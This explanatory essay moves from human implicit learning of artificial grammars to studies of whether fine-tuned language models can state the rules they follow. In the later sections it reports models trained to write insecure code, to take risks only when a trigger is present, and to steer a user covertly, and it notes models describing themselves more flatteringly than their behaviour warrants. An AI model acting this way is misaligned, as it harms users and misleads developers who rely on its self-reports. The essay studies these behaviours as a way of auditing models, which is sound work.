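The guessing criterion uses only the answers that people call pure guesses. Suppose someone sorts 100 strings, half of which follow the grammar, calls 40 of the answers guesses, and gets 26 of those (65%) right. Coin tosses would do at least as well only about 4% of the time. If the result holds across many people, they know something about the grammar without knowing that they do.

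The zero-correlation criterion compares people's confidence in their right and wrong answers. Suppose two people each get 65 of 100 strings right and rate their confidence from 50 (a guess) to 100 (certain). One averages 70 for both right and wrong answers, so this person can't tell when they know the answer and when they are guessing. The other averages 75 for right answers and 60 for wrong ones, and the 15-point gap shows some awareness of which answers are right.

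In a well-known result by Dienes and Perner, which Augusto quotes, people were right 65% of the time when they said they were guessing, and their confidence did not reliably predict their accuracy. The reported statistics imply that there were only ten participants. With a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 79%, which only just excludes chance.

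Dienes and Altmann provide firmer evidence from 40 volunteers, who studied sequences of letters or colours and then sorted new sequences of both kinds:

| Studied | Sorted | Correct overall | Correct when guessing | Confidence gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Colours | 73% | 63% | 5.5 |
| Letters | Letters | 75% | 63% | 5.5 |
| Colours | Letters | 58% | 63% | 1.4 |
| Letters | Colours | 55% | 60% | 0.3 |

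Answers that people called guesses were reliably better than chance in all four rows. With familiar symbols, people also had some idea of when they were right. With new symbols, the confidence gap was too small to distinguish from zero, and guesses were at least as accurate as answers overall.

People's goal while studying also affects how strongly their confidence correlates with their accuracy. In an experiment by Chan, described by Dienes and Altmann, the correlation was 0.20 among people who had only memorised strings and 0.54 among people who had searched for rules.

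Neither criterion tests whether people can state a rule. In *Measuring unconscious knowledge*, Dienes and Scott separate knowing that a string is legal (judgment knowledge) from knowing what makes it legal (structural knowledge). Native speakers often have only judgment knowledge of a sentence, and can be certain that it is wrong without being able to say why. Someone like this would show no unconscious knowledge on either test, yet would still be unable to explain the grammar.

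Dienes and Scott asked 25 people to say what each of their answers was based on. People attributed 81% of their answers to guesswork or intuition, and 65% of these were correct. They attributed the rest to a rule or a memory, and 76% of those were correct. They were also more likely to repeat a mistake on the same string when they had cited a rule or memory both times, as someone applying a wrong rule would. However, the "rule" category relied on people's own claims that they could state the rule if asked.

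### Handing the advice to somebody else

Another way to judge an explanation is to see whether someone else can use it. Dienes and colleagues describe how Mathews and colleagues tested this in 1989. Learners sorted strings for 600 trials and found out after each answer whether it was right. After every ten trials, they gave complete instructions for doing the task. The researchers transcribed each learner's instructions and gave them to a different new person, who tried to sort strings by following them. These "yoked" partners always did substantially worse than the learners.

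The partners' scores can overstate or understate how much the learners put into words. If the instructions include sample strings, partners may pick up regularities that the learner never stated. Partners may also misapply good advice. Stanley and colleagues, who studied this kind of advice for control tasks in the same year, gave people a rule that would have produced almost perfect control, but those people reached only 60%.

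Dienes and colleagues avoided both problems by applying the stated rules themselves. By their measure, learners' explanations conveyed about a third of the skill, or 5 points out of 15. For people who had studied a mixture of legal and illegal strings, the explanations conveyed 2 points out of 10. But these learners explained themselves only once, at the end, while Mathews and colleagues' learners had many chances to improve their instructions.

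### Did the experimenters ask the right question?

Asking people to state rules in general terms may be a poor way to find out what they know. In the test of isolated parts mentioned earlier, Dienes and colleagues showed the same volunteers the beginning of a string, such as MT, and asked whether each of the five letters could come next. Based on their answers, people who had studied only legal strings should have sorted 63% of strings correctly, and they actually sorted 65% correctly. So people who could put a third of their skill into words revealed nearly all of it when asked specific questions. Similarly, people can recognise things they can't recall unaided.

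In 1984, Dulany and colleagues asked people to mark the part of each string that made it legal or illegal. The marked parts accounted for how well people sorted the strings, so the researchers concluded that people were consciously using rules of their own, which overlapped with the grammar. Arthur Reber and others disputed this. One difficulty is that people can mark a part because it feels wrong, without having a rule in mind. The letter test has the same weakness, since a feeling that V could follow MT may be no more explicit than a feeling that a whole string is legal. Researchers also disagree about what sorting measures. Reber treated it as a test of implicit knowledge, while another team, working on a different task, treated it as a test of explicit knowledge.

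Shanks and St. John set two conditions for showing that people have learned something unconsciously. The information criterion requires the experimenter to ask about the knowledge that actually improved performance. The sensitivity criterion requires the test of awareness to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge, or at least as much as the performance test does.

They argue that a widely cited experiment by Pawel Lewicki and colleagues probably met neither condition. People searched for a target that appeared in one of four quarters of a screen. Its position on every seventh trial followed from its positions on trials 1, 3, 4 and 6. People got faster, but nobody could report any of these four-part sequences. However, they didn't need to know the sequences to improve. When the target was in a certain quarter on trial 6, it was twice as likely to appear next in one pair of quarters as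 in the other pair. Anyone who noticed this could predict the right pair two-thirds of the time instead of half, but the experimenters would still have counted them as unaware.

Experimenters can easily make the same mistake with grammars. In the small grammar from earlier, the central rule is that the first letter decides the last. A learner who knows only which letter pairs occur might say "TT is fine, but I never saw MX". An experimenter looking for the central rule would score this answer as a failure, even though the learner has accurately reported what they know.

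The sensitivity criterion also raises a problem for the guessing criterion. Some people may say "guess" whenever they are less than 60% sure, so weak conscious knowledge would make their guesses beat chance. The 2025 study *Implicit learning of unfamiliar tone sandhi patterns in lexical recognition* notes that verbal reports can also miss knowledge that people aren't confident about.

The best reply is that the answers people can't explain behave differently from the others. In Dienes and Scott's second experiment, telling people to look for rules improved their conscious structural knowledge, and a distracting task then harmed it. They did not find the same pattern for unconscious structural knowledge. If "guess" and "intuition" were only labels for weaker conscious knowledge, distraction should have harmed those answers too. *Learning simple and complex artificial grammars* defends the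 guessing criterion because it separates knowledge people can use while distracted from knowledge they can't.

Another reply doesn't depend on what people mean by "guess". In *Implicit Learning of Recursive Context-Free Grammars*, people who were trying to pick the string that broke the pattern still often picked the legal one, which they could have avoided if they had consciously known which one it was.

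It is harder to show that a separate unconscious system does the learning. Hayes and Broadbent reported that generating random letters or digits interfered more with relearning the immediate version of their task than the delayed one, as if only the immediate version needed conscious effort. Green and Shanks could not replicate this. In a second experiment by Dienes and colleagues, generating random numbers while studying lowered people's sorting accuracy from 69% to 62% and had about the same effect on the rules they stated. A single store of knowledge that is easier to use than to describe could explain that. Even Shanks, who doubts that unconscious knowledge exists, found it extremely hard to describe what he knew just after doing a standard implicit learning task.

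### Small samples and missing awareness

Many claims of unconscious learning depend on finding no awareness, but a small experiment can easily miss awareness that is there. *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning* (Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks, 2015) examined this problem in contextual cueing, a task in which people search for a T among Ls and some of the displays repeat. People become faster on the repeated displays but often seem unable to recognise them afterwards.

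The review covered 181 analyses of awareness from 73 studies. In 78.5% of them, awareness was not statistically significant, which researchers usually took as evidence that learning was unconscious. But the other 21.5% were significant, and only about 5% should have been by chance if nobody had been aware. The average effect size, where it could be calculated, was 0.31 standard deviations. The median sample was 16 people, which would detect an effect of that size only about 21% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take 66 to 84 people, depending on the statistical test.

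A small effect on recognition can go with a large effect on speed. A person who recognises two of 12 repeated displays and guesses on the rest will say "seen before" to about 58% of the repeated displays and 50% of the new ones. That difference is easy to miss in a short test. The gain in speed is easier to detect because it is averaged over hundreds of trials.

Some researchers try to avoid the problem by analysing only people who scored at or below chance on recognition. Vadillo and colleagues simulated people in whom a single memory drove both recognition and speed, with separate random errors in each. The whole group was 100 milliseconds faster on repeated displays, and those who scored at or below chance on recognition were still about 70 milliseconds faster. They had the same kind of memory as everyone else, but random error had lowered many of their recognition scores.

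Vadillo and colleagues also analysed the results using Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. Most individual results favoured no awareness, but none did so strongly, while some strongly favoured awareness. The average effect shows that some people recognised some displays, but not that all the learning was conscious. Later work has continued to favour sceptics of unconscious learning, including *No evidence for contextual cueing beyond explicit recognition* (Meyen, Vadillo and colleagues, 2023).

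The criticism applies to only one of the two tests used with grammars. The zero-correlation criterion requires finding no relationship between confidence and accuracy, and ten people are far too few to establish that. The guessing criterion requires guesses to beat chance, which is harder to detect in a small sample. Sceptics therefore need to be careful when guesses don't beat chance. *Bidirectional Transfer between Metaphorical Related Domains in Implicit Learning of Form-Meaning Connections* got that result with 16 people per condition and checked it with a Bayes factor before drawing any conclusion about whether the knowledge was conscious.

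### What does a missing explanation show?

A person who sorts strings better than chance has learned something, even if they can't explain it. But being unable to explain it is weak evidence about whether they learned the rule or only fragments, because people often can't put either kind of knowledge into words.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of people who have learned a rule can state it, and that 1% of people who have learned only fragments can state it anyway. By the formula used earlier for divergent cases, a correct statement provides ln(0.20/0.01), or about 3 nats, of evidence that the person learned the rule. A failure to state it provides only ln(0.99/0.80), or about 0.2 nats, of evidence that they didn't. The 3-nat figure holds only if nobody has told the person the rule, since anyone can repeat a rule they have heard.

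More specific questions make a failure more informative. A human assistant may learn from examples when to ask for permission but be unable to state the principle "ask before doing anything that cannot be undone". If an assistant also sees no need to check before emailing every customer, that is much better evidence that they haven't learned the rule.

An assistant who states a wrong rule, such as "I ask when somebody wants something deleted", may be describing only part of what guides them, so the employer should still watch how they handle the customer email.

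## Can a fine-tuned model state the rule it follows?

Most people who learn a grammar from examples can describe only a small part of what they know, but language models sometimes do better. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and a place called only "City 50337". One example put it 16,900 km from Sydney. No example named the place, and every known city was at least 2,000 km away, so no single distance identified it. They then asked the model which city it was, without any of the distances in the prompt. Across five hidden cities, including Paris, the fine-tuned models named the right city 56% of the time.

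Treutlein and colleagues call this inductive out-of-context reasoning. It is "out of context" because the evidence was in the training data, not the prompt, and "inductive" because the model had to combine many examples. A student model that states its teacher's principle would be doing the same thing, since each transcript shows one decision and none contains the rule.

The researchers tried five tasks:

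| Hidden fact | Training examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A city | Distances and directions | Right name 56% of the time |
| A function with a random name | Single outputs, such as 6 for 19 | Correct definitions for most simple functions, poor ones for more complex formulas |
| A coin's bias, 0.7 or 0.8 | Single flips | Answers revealed the right bias for 22 of 24 models |
| Variables that are each 0 or 1 | Whether sums of them are odd or even | 80% probability on the right value |
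| Two functions without names | Outputs of one or the other | Better than the baseline, but poor |

The last task is the most like learning a principle from transcripts. In the other four, the model could attach what it learned to a name, but nothing in a set of office transcripts names the assistant's rule.

GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers put up to 200 examples in its prompt instead of fine-tuning it, the opposite of what Lampinen and colleagues found with facts. But these tasks were chosen to suit fine-tuning, and the prompted model had to answer without writing out its reasoning. The comparison also helps show when the abstraction happens. Redington and Chater's fragment learners abstracted during the test, and a fine-tuned model might similarly recall some distances and work out the city when asked. A model that can't work out the city from distances in its prompt is unlikely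 to do so from recalled ones, so the abstraction probably took place during training.

### Describing a tendency

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models can also describe their own tendencies when no training example mentions them. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments with open models. They trained one model to prefer risky choices, such as a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one, and another to write code with security holes. A third learned a game in which it had to get the other player to say a secret word, such as "ring", without using the word.

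The researchers then asked questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" They counted 100% of the answers about risk as accurate self-descriptions, 82% of those about code, and 72% and 68% of those about two secret words. The perfect score is the least convincing because one question was whether the model preferred risk or safety, and a model that has learned to pick the risky option may just be picking it again. Describing code as insecure is further from the trained behaviour, so it is better evidence.

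Models do much worse when the question doesn't point to the behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) taught models odd habits, such as bringing up tidal pools in any conversation, and simple rules, such as always choosing the cheapest home. They taught most of these behaviours by context distillation, using a system prompt that described the behaviour to generate answers and keeping only those that showed it. For several kinds of behaviour, they also rejected or rewrote answers that mentioned the instruction. When asked general questions about anything unusual in how they respond, Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 14 billion weights all described the behaviour less than 10% of the time.

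The models had learned more about their behaviour than these answers showed. Shenoy and colleagues trained a small set of added weights, an "introspection adapter", on many models with known behaviours, then attached it to models it had not been trained on. With the adapter, the 14-billion-parameter model described its behaviour 77.3% of the time and the smallest model 37.7%. Even adding one trained vector at a single layer more than doubled the 14-billion-parameter model's original rate. An open question can therefore fail to detect what a model has learned, as it can with people.

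The adapter also produces confident descriptions of behaviours the model doesn't have, which is a serious fault. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tested it on a model that switched to French whenever a prompt contained a certain marker. The adapter never reported this, and at least 99% of its answers described some other behaviour. The paper's own method trains a separate adapter for each model, using that model's activations (the numbers passed between its layers) on its training data. Across eight models, this reduced the share of false reports from 59% to 29%, which is still high for a developer who doesn't know the model's real behaviour.

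That method uses the training data, so it might only be summarising it. Kutsyk and Zieliński checked this by training adapters on five saved versions of the French-switching model. The data was the same each time, but the early versions had hardly learned to switch. For those versions, at most 8% of questions got at least one correct report in five attempts. Once the model had mostly learned the behaviour, the figure rose above 50%. The reports therefore depended on what the model had learned.

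### Five banned ingredients

Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, tested both whether a model followed a rule and whether it could state that rule. The rule banned garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar from recipes. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, wrote recipes for 900 dishes, and a program replaced each banned ingredient with a fixed substitute, such as olive oil for butter. Agarwal fine-tuned the model on the edited recipes without mentioning the ban. In a separate version, training rewarded the model for each banned ingredient it left out of the recipes it wrote.

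Agarwal then asked four questions about each of 100 new dishes. The table shows averages over three training runs, except for the untrained model.

| Question | Untrained | Trained on recipes | Trained by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would you put in? (leaves out all five) | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| What would a chef put in? (names at least one of the five) | 93% | 36% | 14% |
| What would a chef use that you would avoid? (number named, out of five) | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
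| You have been trained to avoid some ingredients. Which? (names at least one) | 65% | 19% | 19% |

Both trained models followed the rule on new dishes but could hardly state it. The second row, on the question about the chef, suggests why. That question is a divergent case, because a cook who avoids garlic can still say that a chef would use it. A model that learned the rule should leave garlic out of its own recipes but still name it for the chef, while one that learned the correlate "never write the word garlic" should leave it out in both cases. The edited recipes fit both the rule and the correlate, but the trained models moved a long way towards the correlate. Agarwal similarly concludes that the models learned to suppress words whoever was supposed to be cooking.

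This also makes the third and fourth rows hard to interpret. A model that has learned not to write "garlic" will fail to list it, whatever else it has learned about the ban. Asking it to pick the banned ingredients from a lettered list and reply with only the letters would be a fairer test.

To teach the distinction directly, Agarwal rewarded another version of the model for leaving the ingredients out of its own recipes and for including them when it described a chef's. It ended up including them almost everywhere, and left out all five in only 3% of its own recipes. Agarwal also added to the edited recipes 20 questions and answers in which the model listed the five ingredients it avoids. The third score stayed at 0.16, but the fourth rose from 19% to 43%, and compliance fell from 90% to 78%. The examples therefore had some effect even though they made up only about 2% of the data, but Agarwal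 ran this test only once.

Agarwal also asked the model which ingredients it would use and compared the answers with the recipes it wrote. For the five ingredients, the answers were right 87.8% of the time. This seems to be only limited evidence that the model could report its rule, because always guessing the more common outcome for each ingredient, whatever the dish, would be right 77.4% of the time.

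A bigger problem is that the 87.8% figure probably describes a model that wasn't following the ban, so it is poor evidence that a model following the ban could report it. Agarwal doesn't say which version of the model wrote the recipes behind the figure, but only 19% of them left out garlic. A model that leaves out all five ingredients in 90% of dishes must leave out garlic in at least 90%. The reported accuracies imply that the other four ingredients were missing from 73%, 94%, 72% and 67% of the recipes. If the five omissions were independent, about 6% of recipes would leave out all five ingredients, which is close to the untrained model's 4% and the 3% after the failed reward.

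The same rates imply that a typical recipe contained about 1.75 of the five ingredients. A model that knew the rule perfectly would then name about 1.75 per dish in answer to the third question, since a chef wouldn't use the rest. The fall from 0.48 to 0.16 should therefore be judged against 1.75, not five. The untrained model had no rule to report, so its 0.48 doesn't reflect knowledge of one.

The study clearly shows a model obeying a ban without being able to list what is banned, but its training data differ from those used in context distillation. A program replaced words in finished recipes, so the answers contained no trace of a teacher thinking about the ban. In context distillation, a teacher with the rule in its prompt might write "I'll use olive oil instead of butter", which would give the student practice at naming what it avoids.

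### One added vector

Why would training on choices ever teach a model to describe them? Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, propose that fine-tuning often just adds the same vector v to a model's activations h, whatever the text:

h′ = h + v

They trained Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, with LoRA, the method of training a small set of added weights. At rank 1, LoRA comes close to this by construction. A layer that used to compute Wx from its input x now computes

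Wx + s (a · x) b

where W holds the original weights, s is a constant, and training sets the vectors a and b. The added part always points along b, and the text affects only its size and sign. Wang and colleagues used rank 64, which allows 64 independent directions. For most of their tasks, the additions still lay almost entirely along one line, even on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. When they skipped LoRA and trained a single vector directly, the models answered questions about what they had learned at least as well.

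For a model trained to make safe choices, the researchers found that the vocabulary words closest to the vector included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages. A push towards caution would make the model both choose the safe option and answer "safety" when asked what it prefers. The choice and the description would then have a common cause, and neither would require the model to examine itself.

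A vector like this represents a broad concept more than a rule. In the running example, it could make the assistant ask before emailing every customer and correctly describe itself as careful. Neither the behavior nor the description would show that the assistant had learned the condition "cannot be undone".

Conditions do seem harder to report. In another task, the model learned to take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger. A single vector was enough to produce this behaviour almost perfectly on new examples. It may have worked by changing which earlier words the model attended to, so that it had an effect only when the trigger was present. But when Wang and colleagues asked the model whether its behaviour depended on a trigger, it answered poorly whether it had been trained with the vector or with LoRA, and in both cases it scored below the untrained model. Betley and colleagues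 got better results on the same task, so the failure may be specific to this model or training method.

The training method affects whether a model can state the rule it follows. When Wang and colleagues trained added weights in every layer, the model learned the hidden functions and cities but could say almost nothing about them. Training one well-chosen layer made it much better at describing the functions and somewhat better at naming the cities. They think training every layer led to overfitting. A model can therefore fail to state a rule because of where in the network the training stored it.

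A model can learn to describe its own trained behavior with very little training capacity. Bozoukov and colleagues got 85% accurate self-descriptions about insecure code from a rank-1 adapter in a single layer, slightly more than from rank 32 in all layers. On the secret words, the rank-1 adapter did a little worse than rank 32 (56% versus 66%). The vectors for risk and for insecure code had almost nothing in common, and swapping them gave only 10% to 22% accurate self-descriptions. A model seems to learn to describe each tendency as it learns the tendency itself, so it may be able to report one trained tendency but not another.

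### Does the report have the same cause as the behaviour?

A model's report can match its behaviour by luck or common sense. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, reserve the word "introspection" for reports that are accurate and arise from the process they describe. They trained models to choose products for 100 fictional characters. Gregor Samsa, for example, might weigh noise, price and three other features of washing machines. The researchers drew the weights at random, so the models couldn't work them out from common sense, and no training example stated them.

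In one study, researchers estimated each character's weights from the model's choices and also asked the model to state them. With Qwen3-32B, after 1,000 training steps, the estimated weights had a correlation of 0.82 with the true weights but only 0.25 with the stated ones. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The model had learned to choose well long before it could state its weights accurately. Smaller models learned to choose about as well but never learned to report their weights accurately.

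In a single run, the 32-billion-parameter model could reason in writing before it answered, and its reports were fairly accurate throughout. It might have generated some hypothetical choices and inferred the weights from them, but the researchers didn't test this.

During training, the information about preferences moved to earlier layers. The researchers suggest that a model can report a preference only if it stores it early enough for the later layers to put it into words. To test this, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers of a 14-billion-parameter model, and its reports became much more accurate. This is good evidence that where a model stores a preference affects how well it can report it. It may also explain why an introspection adapter helps, if the adapter uses information that the ordinary path from question to answer doesn't reach.

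Atkinson and colleagues then tested whether a model's internals could show which reports to trust. They made 32 pairs of models that chose equally well, but only one model in each pair reported accurately. They then measured how much choosing and reporting relied on the same added weights, with 1 meaning complete overlap. Accurate reporters averaged 0.34 (standard deviation 0.26) and inaccurate ones 0.08 (standard deviation 0.10). If the scores were normally distributed, a cut-off at 0.2 would reject about 30% of the accurate reporters and accept about 12% of the inaccurate ones. The overlap score can distinguish groups of models, but it isn't yet reliable enough to decide whether to believe a particular assistant.

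### Three ways to go wrong

A developer who compares a student's statements with its behavior can find three problems. The student may follow the rule without stating it, as Agarwal's models nearly did. It may state the rule but break it, as the clerk model did when it endorsed the charter and chose crews for profit. Or its statement may be correct but unrelated to its training, because any sensible assistant would say the same.

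This third problem is common. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how 12 versions of models from six companies behaved in nine tests. One test recorded how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected. They then asked for predictions of how each model's behaviour would vary from one situation to another:

| Who predicted what | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
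|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| The model about AI in general, from a description | 0.16 |
| The model about itself, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model about AI in general, from the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models about themselves, from the exact questions | 0.35 |

A model's prediction about itself was no better than its prediction about AI in general, and other models' answers were at least as useful. Asking about "you" mostly made the answers more flattering. On harmful behaviours, models working from a description estimated their own rates as 15 percentage points lower than those of AI in general. Larger models were no better at identifying what was distinctive about themselves. None of these models had just been trained on a particular rule, so the study doesn't show that a student can't report one. It does show that a developer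 needs to ask the model the same question before fine-tuning, as a control.

| Problem | Customer email and backed-up file | Student's statement | Statement before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows without stating | Right | Missing or wrong | Not informative |
| States without following | Wrong | Right | Not informative |
| Repeats general knowledge | Right or wrong | Right | Just as good |
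| None: states what it learned | Right | Right | Worse |

A well-behaved assistant would be expected to say "Ask before doing anything that cannot be undone." Suppose that 60% of students that learned this principle state it when asked, and that 50% of students that learned only "ask when the request says delete" state it too. A correct statement is then ln(0.60/0.50), or about 0.2 nats, of evidence that the student learned the principle, compared with about 3 nats for people who had never heard the rule.

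To get stronger evidence, a developer could add a detail the model couldn't guess from common sense, as Atkinson and colleagues did with their random weights. One student might learn from transcripts where the assistant asks before emailing more than 12 people, and another from transcripts where the threshold is 40. If each student states the threshold from its own training, it can't be repeating general knowledge.

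A statement can also be true but incomplete. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) devised a test for this called plug-in evaluation. They taught a small Gemma model new words for styles of answer, such as flattering or very short ones, by training only the numbers that represent each word. They asked the model what each word meant, then put its description into a prompt in place of the word. On average, the new words produced 92% of the intended change in style, and the model's longer descriptions produced 83%. But for a word that made the model overuse "like", the description produced only 32%.

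The test measures how a description affects a model, and a person might understand the description differently. When asked for synonyms of its word for one-sentence answers, the model gave "lack". Asking it for "a lack answer" shortened its answers from an average of 43 sentences to 16, though few people would take that phrase to mean a short answer.

The same test would work for the office assistant. If the student's stated rule is "I ask before deleting files", the developer can put that sentence in the system prompt of an untrained copy and give both models the customer email. If the student asks for approval and the copy sends the email, the student has learned something that rule doesn't cover.
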